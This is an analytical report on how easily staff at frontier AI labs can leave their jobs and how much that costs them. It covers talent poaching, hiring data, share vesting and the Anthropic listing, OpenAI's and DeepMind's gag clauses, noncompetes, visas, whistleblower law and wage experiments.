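In the summer of 2025 Meta began recruiting for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to leading researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent that year pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Such packages usually depend on shares and on staying for several years, so a recruit may receive far less than the headline figure.

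Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that his employees were staying anyway. This could mean that they were willing to give up a great deal of money for Anthropic's culture or mission. They may also have expected its shares to rise, as they later did. By June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK. Some employees who turned Meta down on principle may have ended up richer than if they had accepted.

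Meta attracted researchers with money, but Axios reports that several prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. A job that turns out badly is apparently not much of a risk for a star researcher, because other labs are still interested.

Even better-known people moved in 2026. On 19 May Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced that he was joining the Anthropic team that runs the first and largest stage of training its models. Shazeer announced on 18 June that he was leaving Google, and Jumper did the same the next day. Two of Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

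In August four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the new company's founding investors and will supply its computing power, according to Nusca (2026), in *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news that Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind. The departures became public the same day, so it is hard to say how much of the fall they caused.

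Other former staff have started companies without their old employer's help. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 people from OpenAI to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it in February 2025. By June it had about 60 people.

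A start-up may be the best outside option for a star researcher who objects to an employer's customers, because a founder can choose different ones. But the start-up still needs investors and a lot of computing power, and the companies that supply these include the founder's former employer. Founders may not stay long, either. By July 2026 Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said being a co-founder had affected her health, and days later The Information reported she was returning to OpenAI.

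Weng's reported return and Shazeer's career suggest that star researchers can leave a lab without damaging their standing there. Three years after Shazeer left over the chatbot, Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back and made him joint leader of Gemini. He stayed for less than two years. However, neither had left to accuse an employer of endangering the public, and a company might be slower to welcome back someone who had.

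Some researchers can also move to Chinese technology companies. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* gives several examples. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run its research on foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its products. Yao Shunyu, who was born in 1998, left OpenAI for Tencent. He joined in December 2025 and was in charge of all its foundation models by July 2026. Such jobs can bring more authority than a researcher would have at an American lab, but few people are in a position to take them.

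### Engineers, safety staff and everyone else

Ordinary engineers still have decent prospects, though they do not receive personal offers from Zuckerberg. SignalFire's 2026 report compares hiring with 2019 levels, before the pandemic and the boom that followed. It covers start-ups backed by leading investors and twelve large companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

| Change in hiring since 2019 | Large companies | Start-ups |
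|---|---|---|
| Engineering | down 11% | up 7% |
| Product management | down 39% | up 2% |
| Marketing | down 36% | down 18% |
| Design | down 48% | down 22% |
| New graduates | down about 65% | down about 76% |

Engineers with AI skills have done better than engineers in general. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, the share of engineers who specialise in AI and machine learning has grown by 39% and the share of research engineers by 28%. An experienced engineer who leaves a frontier lab should therefore be able to find another technical job. It probably won't pay as well, because few employers outside the labs can offer equity that has risen as quickly.

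Someone who joined a lab straight from university and wants to leave after a year is in a weaker position. Companies have cut back most on beginners, and they sometimes give jobs advertised as junior to experienced people. A year at OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably help them stand out, but they would still be competing for junior jobs, where the market is worst.

Layoffs elsewhere in the technology industry also weaken lab engineers' position in the job market, even if the labs cut no jobs. SignalFire lists recent cuts at companies including Meta, Block and LinkedIn, and notes that Cisco cut about 4,000 jobs despite record quarterly revenue. In *AI #192*, part of a weekly newsletter on AI, thezvi writes that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 workers in October 2026. Buyouts are voluntary, but people who accept them may start looking for work.

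SignalFire reports that there are now more experienced candidates for each technology job than at any time in the past decade. This makes it harder for an engineer who resigns to find an equally good job, and easier for the lab to fill the vacancy. Both effects reduce the engineer's leverage, but they should be smaller for people with rare skills. For example, a former Cisco engineer may be able to maintain a lab's billing system but probably can't take over training its next model.

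Engineers have suffered less from layoffs than their colleagues. At Block, they made up less than 30% of those laid off, which was smaller than their share of the workforce. Job options have shrunk much more for designers, marketers and product managers. Their pay at a lab may also include stock they could not expect to get elsewhere, so they have a lot to lose by leaving.

Some non-technical staff have better prospects inside the industry than outside it. SignalFire found that six frontier labs employ proportionally more people in recruitment, finance and law than the big technology companies do. Human resources and recruitment staff make up 9.2% of the labs' workforces, finance staff 5.1% and lawyers 2.3%. A lab lawyer can presumably move to another lab easily. A lawyer who objects to the whole industry would have to look elsewhere, though lawyers have many other possible employers.

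Safety researchers with strong machine-learning skills could take an ordinary engineering job at almost any lab, but they would then stop doing safety work or, worse in their view, help make models more powerful. Those who want to continue with safety can choose between the few labs with large safety teams and a small number of outside organisations. These include the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, and non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research.

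Charities and government institutes have no shares to offer. If shares make up nearly two-thirds of a typical safety researcher's pay, as they do of Anthropic's personnel costs, then a non-profit that matched the researcher's salary would pay only a little over a third as much in total. That drop may be very hard for someone who joined six months ago, though a researcher who has already sold shares worth several million dollars may not mind it.

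Work outside the labs has become more like work inside them. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but advised its own employees not to share some information, such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. A safety researcher who moves to METR may therefore be able to continue some of the same work, with more independence but less access and much less money.

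A job at a public institute can also be stressful. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс* cites a Financial Times report that several employees of the AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave because of stress. They had to test unreleased models on a tight schedule while worrying about how quickly the technology was advancing. Someone who quits a lab because competition leaves too little time for testing may face the same problem at the institute, since the labs decide when their models are ready.

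OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into the handling of sensitive information. The company said that they had broken clear policies and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Employers worried about leaks might now hesitate to hire them, but a non-profit might value their record of pressing for outside oversight.

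Policy staff are the hardest group to assess. Zeki excludes them and SignalFire does not report on them separately. They know how labs work and how governments regulate them, which should interest think tanks, law firms and public agencies as well as other labs. But they cannot show their ability with a benchmark score or a well-known system, and they depend heavily on personal contacts and trust. A reputation for disloyalty may therefore hurt a policy specialist more than an engineer.

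### How much an employer loses when someone leaves

The harm a departure does to a lab is hard to measure, because people often leave organisations that are already in trouble. If a lab's next model is late after three researchers resign, the resignations may have caused the delay, or the researchers may have left because they saw it coming. The same uncertainty now applies to Google, whose Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind its June target in August, during a run of departures.

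Economists have tried to avoid the difficulty by studying unexpected deaths, which remove people from their jobs for reasons unrelated to how well the employer is doing. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), Jäger and Heining used German administrative records to compare small firms that had such a death, about 34,000 in all, with similar firms where nobody had died. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the usual wage, the death should not affect the remaining workers' pay.

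After a worker died, the remaining workers earned higher wages on average and became more likely to stay with the firm. The employer evidently could not find a perfect replacement from outside, so it relied more on its remaining staff. Wages rose for colleagues in the same occupation, but when a manager or a highly skilled worker died, wages fell for people in other occupations, which suggests that their work had depended on that person. Firms had more trouble hiring from outside where few people nearby did the same kind of job.

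The results imply that a resignation could strengthen the position of the people who stay. If two engineers understand a training system and one of them quits in protest, the lab needs the other more than before, and has good reason to listen to that person's complaints or offer them a large raise. The study also suggests that a lab would struggle most to replace specialists whose skills are rare in the outside market. But the study looked at small German firms, and in a company with thousands of employees, someone else can often cover for a missing colleague.

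The closest evidence on star researchers comes from academic science. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines how co-authors fared after 112 eminent life scientists died prematurely and unexpectedly. Compared with similar scientists whose star collaborators survived, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on whether co-authors worked on similar ideas to the star than on whether they worked in the same place, so the star's contribution seems to have been mainly intellectual.

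This decline is substantial, but smaller than one might expect from the pay of star AI researchers. Suppose a star at a lab has 50 close collaborators, and each produces work worth $1.25 million a year (the earlier example's $5,000 a day for 250 days). If their output falls by 5% to 8%, the lab loses between $3.1 million and $5 million a year, in addition to the star's own work. The loss among collaborators alone would take at least ten years to reach the $50 million used earlier as the cost of replacing a star. The $50 million figure is realistic only if the star's own work is extremely valuable, investors react badly, or other people leave too.

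Unlike a death, a resignation is often followed by other departures. Jumper's colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. Hurd told Fortune that more people than usual were leaving the lab to start companies and taking friends with them. A star who resigns may also help a competitor, so the old employer loses their work and faces stronger competition. But a person who resigns can usually spend some weeks explaining unfinished work to a successor, and the company can sometimes keep a connection with them. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, so it will benefit if the researchers who left Google succeed, and their departure hurts it less than a move to OpenAI would have.

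## What contracts, shares and the law make leaving cost

Experienced engineers who resign from a frontier lab can usually find another job, but they may forfeit shares worth more than that job will ever pay. Some have also signed contracts that restrict where they can work next or what they can say about their old employer. Those on work visas have to find a new sponsor quickly.

### How share awards tie staff to a lab

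Labs pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest gradually, typically over four years. Someone who leaves halfway through keeps the half that has vested and forfeits the rest. Many companies also have a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests.

Some awards are stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. On 30 September, Anthropic's outstanding options had an average price of $2.91, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. At that price, someone with 100,000 vested options could pay $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million at the $83 listing price.

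Other awards are restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that the employee does not have to pay for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of Anthropic's units require four years of service and also depended on the company going public. Until November, even employees who had completed their service did not own the shares.

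Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which can keep people who hold options from leaving. Many start-ups give leavers only about 90 days to exercise their vested options. Depending on the type of option, an American employee may owe tax on the gain as soon as they exercise, even if they aren't allowed to sell the shares. An engineer without much cash may have to stay until the company arranges a sale.

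Such a sale is called a tender offer, and the company decides who can take part. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Only people with at least two years at the company qualified, so someone who had resigned on principle after 18 months could not have sold any shares in that offer.

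When a company goes public, a lock-up usually prevents staff from selling shares for another three to six months. This gives them less reason to stay than vesting does, because the lock-up applies whether or not they leave. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that Anthropic's first release of shares covered current and former employees. Someone whose shares have vested can resign and wait for the lock-up to end.

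### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The seven co-founders must keep most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

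Most employees will later have to sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Anthropic wants to be able to share sensitive information with staff without worrying that they will trade on it. If this works, employees may hear more about decisions they could object to.

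OpenAI is still private. In June Sam Altman told staff to expect a listing within a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a similar message in August. By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The same article reports that private investors had shown less interest than OpenAI hoped, so it had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

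OpenAI's staff therefore still depend on sales the company arranges, such as one at $687.69 a share that Altman announced in June. These sales have been larger than Anthropic's were before it listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026), so some long-serving employees may already have plenty of cash. The delay gives the others a reason to stay, unless they expect the valuation to keep falling.

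OpenAI has reduced what new staff lose by leaving early. In 2025 it shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six, and The Wall Street Journal reported that December that it was abolishing the cliff. Previously, a recruit who discovered an objectionable project in the third month had to stay until the cliff or leave with no shares. Without a cliff, they can leave with the shares they have earned so far. The change doesn't help someone with three years of a valuable award left to vest, because they would still forfeit those shares by leaving.

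A stock market listing at one lab can also make staff at another more willing to leave. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which is already public, so they can sell them soon after vesting but cannot expect them to rise in value as quickly as shares in an unlisted rival. This is presumably why the DeepMind employees who spoke to Fortune gave shares in unlisted rivals as one reason for the recent departures.

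### What leaving a year early costs

Employees who joined Anthropic in 2024 have a great deal to lose. In *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, Weinberg cites a New York Times analysis of the company's prospectus. The analysis found that, on average, someone who received options on $1 million of stock that year would now have about $66 million of stock once the options vested.

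Suppose that an engineer received such an award in December 2024, that it vests in equal monthly parts over four years, and that the share price does not change. The figures are before tax.

| Engineer leaves in | Keeps | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $33 million | $33 million |
| December 2027 | $49.5 million | $16.5 million |
| December 2028 | $66 million | nothing |

Leaving a year early costs the engineer $16.5 million, or about $45,000 for each day of the final year. This assumes equal monthly vesting, which fits an award described in the prospectus. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in April 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that about 8.17 million had not vested at the end of 2025, the number that would remain after 20 months of equal monthly vesting over four years.

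An engineer who joins now and receives $1 million in stock units would forfeit only $250,000 by leaving a year early. The two engineers have the same contract and forfeit the same proportion of their award, so the difference comes entirely from the growth in the share price.

This growth also makes the job market less useful to the 2024 recruit. A rival can easily match the salary, and perhaps a new recruit's award, but is unlikely to offer an ordinary engineer $33 million to replace unvested stock. The engineer may have several job offers, none worth nearly as much as staying.

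The company's option holders together had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion would mostly go to people who kept working there. The gains are very unevenly spread because early recruits received options at much lower prices.

### How sudden wealth holds people and then frees them

Andrew Benson runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies. He told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic before the listing, because they knew how much they would miss out on, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. The previous section's estimate of about seven departures a year per 100 research and engineering staff fits this account, but it would also fit if people stayed because they liked the company.

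Once people can sell their shares, the money may instead make leaving easier. The engineer in the example could have sold about $3.3 million of vested stock on the first day. After tax, that might cover a decade of ordinary living expenses, and would make it much easier to take a job at a non-profit. The unvested shares would still be worth $16.5 million, but that matters less to someone who already has $33 million.

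Estimates of how many employees are in this position vary widely. Hill estimates that about 96% of Anthropic's staff have more than $1 million and that 600 people have more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Sacra counts only vested shares and assumes a somewhat lower company valuation, which may explain much of the gap. Its figure is the better guide to how many people could afford to resign now, because employees who leave forfeit their unvested shares.

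CNBC's average of $44 million per employee is less helpful. CNBC divided a combined stake of $232 billion among the whole workforce. If that total includes the co-founders, who own more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.

It is too soon to know how many Anthropic employees will leave, but economists have studied earlier listings. In *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie used US census records to follow workers at companies that went public. A listing led more employees to leave for start-ups but did not change departures to established firms. The researchers attributed the increase partly to employees' new wealth, which made it easier to take risks. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that planned to list but withdrew, and found that skilled inventors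 were more likely to leave those that listed.

These studies suggest that Anthropic should expect more departures, but they don't suggest that many will be protests. Newly rich employees may leave to start a company or to rest. A lab would also lose some leverage over those who stay, since people who no longer need the job risk less by complaining.

Shares can discourage criticism of a company even after they vest. People who leave without selling still have most of their money invested in the company. Someone with $33 million of stock would lose $1.65 million if a public warning lowered the price by 5%. Selling the shares removes this reason to stay silent.

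Employees who plan to give their money away may feel more bound by their shares than others do. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* describes a scheme in which Anthropic staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one for one. Employees who resign have fewer vested shares to pledge, so an early hire who planned to donate could forfeit several times as much for charity as for themselves.

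According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, Amodei is worried about keeping people committed to the mission as well as recruiting them. Some employees might leave because they no longer need a salary, while others might stay for their unvested shares after they stop believing in the mission.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused, although he believed he would lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. He later wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had given them up so that he could criticise the company.

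On 17 May, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. She wrote that it barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

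Companies often offer leavers extra money in return for their silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Someone who had worked there for four years and never received a severance payment could still lose nearly all of that pay by declining to sign an agreement to stay silent. People who signed could not warn their colleagues about the threat, which helped keep it hidden.

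Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published company documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. The documents that set up the holding company for staff equity gave OpenAI broad powers over vested shares, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign the exit agreement. It could also exclude people from tender offers, which would have left them owning shares they could not sell.

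The next day OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where it had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June it said current and former staff could take part equally in tender offers.

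OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of its becoming public. Kokotajlo had left the month before, but his departure alone had not led to the change. The publicity had more effect because it threatened OpenAI's relations with its whole workforce and with potential recruits, who could all imagine receiving the same letter when they left.

The concession also cost OpenAI no revenue and did not affect its products, because by its own account it had never used the power to cancel shares. The case is good evidence that staff and former staff can change the terms of their own employment, but weaker evidence that they could make a lab cancel a large contract or delay a model.

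The reversal did not undo the effect the agreements had before May 2024. People who had signed may have stayed silent about matters that were important at the time, and nobody knows how many warnings, if any, they withheld. Kokotajlo was unusual in being willing to lose $1.7 million, and agreements that deter nearly everyone else from speaking can still keep most criticism private.

### DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

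More than two years later, a similar clause at Google DeepMind became public. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for as long as she lived. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned for similar reasons, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024.

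According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch said the clause contained no exception for legally protected disclosures. He had raised the matter formally with Google in September, and nothing had changed. The article also reports that British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging system, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

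On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently changed the terms for new hires so that the clause no longer applied after they left. New hires still cannot disparage the company while they work there. Existing contracts did not change, and current staff told The Washington Post they wanted Google to delete the clause from those too, NDTV reported.

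Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that the company was looking to amend existing employees' contracts retroactively. As of 5 December, Google had not publicly confirmed this or said when it might happen. Until the contracts are amended, a current employee who plans to leave and speak has an executive's promise and a contract that contradicts it.

The promise has some value, because a court would probably be reluctant to help Google punish someone who had relied on it. But executives and policies can change, and employees would have to trust an internal message for the rest of their lives. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable anyway and thought it must be meant to intimidate people. Even an unenforceable clause can do this, because few people want to pay lawyers to find out whether it is enforceable.

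DeepMind's staff accepted Google's clause while they were working for the company, often years before they had anything to criticise, whereas departing OpenAI employees could at least consider what they wanted to say before signing theirs. There is no report that Google threatened to take back vested shares, so Liguori and Kirsch risked a lawsuit rather than the loss of their shares.

Such lawsuits do happen. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*, and the company, now Meta, took legal action that prevents her from discussing it. *Why Emily Maitlis asked the Facebook whistleblower to leave* (Baggs and Maitlis, 2026) reports that Wynn-Williams had to leave a studio in May 2026 so that an interview about the book could continue. Meta denies the book's allegations. The episode has brought the book publicity, and a company that sues a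 critic risks the same result, but the critic still has to pay for a lawyer.

DeepMind conceded less than OpenAI, and more slowly. Google took nine days to promise not to enforce the clause, and more than a month later it had not announced new contracts for existing staff. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind employees think the bad publicity also made managers more cautious in dealing with their union campaign. These employees are hardly neutral, but they are better placed than outsiders to notice a change in tone.

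### Noncompetes in Britain and California

A noncompete can temporarily keep people who resign from taking their best outside option. The rules differ greatly between California and Britain, where most frontier labs employ their researchers. California does not enforce noncompetes against employees, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere. British courts enforce them if they are reasonable, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* explains. The clause must usually protect something legitimate, such as trade secrets, and last no longer than necessary.

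| | Google DeepMind, London | A lab in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before joining a rival | six to twelve months for some researchers | none |
| Pay during the wait | full pay, reportedly | not applicable |
| Wait before joining a university or charity | probably none | none |

Google says it uses noncompetes selectively and that its contracts follow market standards. Some DeepMind researchers have considered moving to California to escape their noncompetes. This could work for someone who settles there before changing jobs, but a British court might still apply the contract to a person with strong ties to Britain.

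In the second section's calculation, someone who spends a year on full pay loses no pay between jobs, so the main loss is time. AI changes so quickly that a researcher's knowledge can become dated in a year, and a rival with a vacant post may prefer someone who can start immediately. Waiting can also make a share award much less valuable. Anthropic's valuation rose from less than $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years, so a recruit who had to wait twelve months could have missed much of the increase.

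A noncompete clause matters most to someone who wants to keep building frontier models at a lab they trust more. An engineer who leaves for a university, a charity or a regulator is usually not joining a competitor, so the clause discourages moves between labs more than it discourages leaving the industry. It also gives the employer time to replace the person before a rival benefits from what they know.

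### Work visas

Many foreign staff have limited time to sort out their immigration status after they resign. In the United States, people on the H-1B visa for skilled workers or the O-1 visa for people with extraordinary ability normally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, move to a different visa or leave the country. In Britain, the Home Office usually cuts a skilled worker's remaining permission to stay to about 60 days once it learns that the job has ended.

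A well-known researcher can probably arrange another job before resigning, and a large lab will have immigration lawyers to handle the transfer. The 60-day deadline is harder for an ordinary engineer who wants to leave the industry, because a small charity may never have sponsored a visa. The deadline also gives visa holders a reason to leave quietly, since someone who denounces an employer and then starts looking for work has only those 60 days to find a company willing to hire them anyway.

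Applying for permanent residence can tie staff to their employer for longer. Applicants born in India or China can wait many years for an American green card, and changing employers at the wrong stage can force them to repeat part of the process. An engineer in that position may lose more than their shares by leaving, especially if their children go to school in the United States.

A noncompete can put a departing employee's visa at risk. If DeepMind keeps the employee on its payroll during the waiting period, the visa should normally remain valid. If DeepMind ends the employment and pays the employee to stay away from rivals, they may have 60 days to find a sponsor in another industry.

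### What the law protects

Staff who speak out have some legal protection, but most whistleblower laws were written for employees who discover crimes. Much of what worries lab employees is legal. The law generally doesn't stop a company from training a more powerful model than its safety researchers think wise, or from selling a model to the armed forces. The table shows how the main rules treat legal conduct that an employee believes is dangerous.

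| Rule | Covers lawful but dangerous conduct? | Who the employee can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic and the employee works on such risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill (proposed) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Regulators, Congress, the employer |
| EU rules | Rarely, since the report must usually concern a breach of EU law | The employer, authorities and sometimes the public |
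| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety | The employer, regulators and sometimes the press |
| US National Labor Relations Act | Yes, if staff act together and the issue affects them as employees | Colleagues, the employer and often the public |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies that train the largest models from punishing or silencing staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

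The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who finds that a model gives dangerous help with viruses has a strong case, but an engineer who notices the same thing may have to rely on more general laws. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so it gives little help to an employee who thinks a Pentagon contract with "any lawful use" terms will get people killed. It does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

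Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. The bill would cover far more people than SB 53 and would not require a risk of mass casualties. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

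From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive applies to former staff, contractors and job applicants, and protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public faces imminent danger. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a careless release could be a breach. But the act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. It also gives little protection to staff in London or San Francisco, whose employers are subject to British or American employment law.

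British law is more generous in letting a worker report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even in another country, without showing that anyone has broken the law. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent such a protected disclosure. Google's clause therefore could not lawfully stop a DeepMind researcher from giving the relevant authority evidence that a model endangers people.

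Section 43J leaves much of the clause intact. A disclosure is protected only if it conveys information, such as a test result, and the worker reasonably believes that making it is in the public interest. The law probably does not protect an opinion such as "Google's leaders are reckless". Disclosure to the press has to meet stricter conditions than disclosure to an employer or regulator. A disclosure that is itself a crime gets no protection, which rules out most classified details. Much of what leavers want to say is general criticism, so Google's promise not to enforce the clause matters even though section 43J exists.

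Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act also protects American employees, unionized or not, who act together for "mutual aid or protection". The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that this can include political advocacy connected with their interests as employees, as HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* explains. A petition for the right to refuse weapons work concerns the signers' own jobs, so it should be easier to defend than one that only asks the company to stop selling to the Pentagon.

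The protection also does not cover most managers, who at a lab may include the people with the most leverage, and employees can lose it through the way they protest. Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins in 2024 over an Israeli government contract. It said they had disrupted its offices. The workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, but HR NEWS found no public outcome two and a half years later. Most of them had presumably needed another job by then.

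Anthropic's listing gives its staff one more legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If a lab told investors that it tested every model thoroughly, and an employee knew that it did not, the employee could be protected for reporting the false statement even if the poor testing was legal. The law does not help when a company is open about taking a risk. Google's and Meta's American employees already have this protection.

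These laws mainly protect people whom an employer has punished. Someone who resigns on principle usually has no claim to their unvested shares, unless they can show that the company drove them out. The engineer in the earlier example could make a protected report to California's attorney general, then resign and still forfeit $33 million.

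## Experiments and surveys on employer ethics and job choice

Someone with $33 million in unvested shares has a strong reason to stay at a lab whatever it does. People still choosing an employer have much less to lose. Economists have run experiments to measure how much pay they will give up to work for an employer they approve of. Most participants were students or temporary workers, so the results are better evidence about recruitment than about resignations.

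### What applicants give up for a good employer

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. She recruited 500 American workers and got usable answers from 434. While the workers waited to hear whether they qualified for a one-minute job interpreting images, about four in five read that the company gave to charity, and the rest saw no such message.

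Burbano then asked each worker for the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. She set the wage at random, and only workers whose minimum was low enough could do the job, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Those who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. The difference, about 12%, was only marginally significant.

Workers with the best records responded to the message much more strongly. Those with perfect approval ratings normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but the message cut that premium by about 6 cents. If the same were true of AI researchers, a lab with a bad reputation would have the most trouble recruiting its top candidates.

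In a second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a website where freelancers bid for work. Some of the 79 applicants read a message saying that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. A few very high bids explain much of this gap, which shrank to about $30 when Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for applicants' characteristics. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have made the company seem more professional as well as more ethical.

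Applicants may like an ethical employer for selfish reasons. In a follow-up survey of the Mechanical Turk workers who saw the charity message, 46% agreed it was a sign the employer could be trusted. Workers who thought the company would treat its employees well asked for less money. A researcher who has worked at a lab for three years already knows how it treats its staff, so they would learn little from a donation to charity. But a broken promise about safety might make them doubt the lab's promises to employees too.

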